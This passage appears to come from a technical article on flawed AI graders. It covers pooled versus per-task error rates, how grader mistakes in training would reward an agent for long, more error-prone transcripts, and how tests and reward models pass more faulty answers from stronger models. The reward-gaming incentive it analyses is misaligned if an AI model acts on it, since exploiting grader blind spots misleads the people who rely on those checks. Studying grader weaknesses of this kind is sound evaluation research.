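Pooled error rates can also lead a team to choose the wrong selection rule. Iyengar used them to set the passing score for an LLM that checked software fixes, and the result was 2.36 points worse than the best possible choice. Letting the error rates vary between tasks reduced that gap to 0.33 points.

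### When the grader trains the agent

In training, a grader's verdicts influence what the agent does next. With the example's error rates, A's short transcripts would pass 71% of the time and B's long ones 89%. An agent that could work either way would get more reward for producing long transcripts like B's, even though those fail more often. Among the long transcripts, a sound one is only 16 percentage points more likely to pass than a faulty one, so the agent would have little incentive to avoid late errors. These conclusions are based on invented numbers, not measurements of long agent transcripts.

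The closest evidence comes from mathematics. Rao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. Choosing the preferred answers from 16 attempts per problem gave about three times as many training pairs as choosing them from two, but the resulting model averaged 20.7% on five benchmarks, compared with 21.7% for the model trained on pairs from two attempts. The researchers attribute the drop to lucky guesses with faulty reasoning. However, the difference is small, and they also argue that learning from rare answers makes training less stable even if every label is correct. Wrongly passed answers may therefore not be the only cause.

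A grader's error rates can also change as the agent improves. Iyengar studied programs that 17 models wrote for the HumanEval benchmark and found that the standard tests passed 1.5% of the faulty programs by the weakest model, Vicuna-7B, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models similarly passed wrong mathematics answers from a larger Llama model more often than those from a smaller one. Resetting the threshold for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, removed this pattern. A grader that returns only pass or fail has no threshold to adjust, so a team has to label new transcripts after each round of training to find out whether the grader's sensitivity has fallen.
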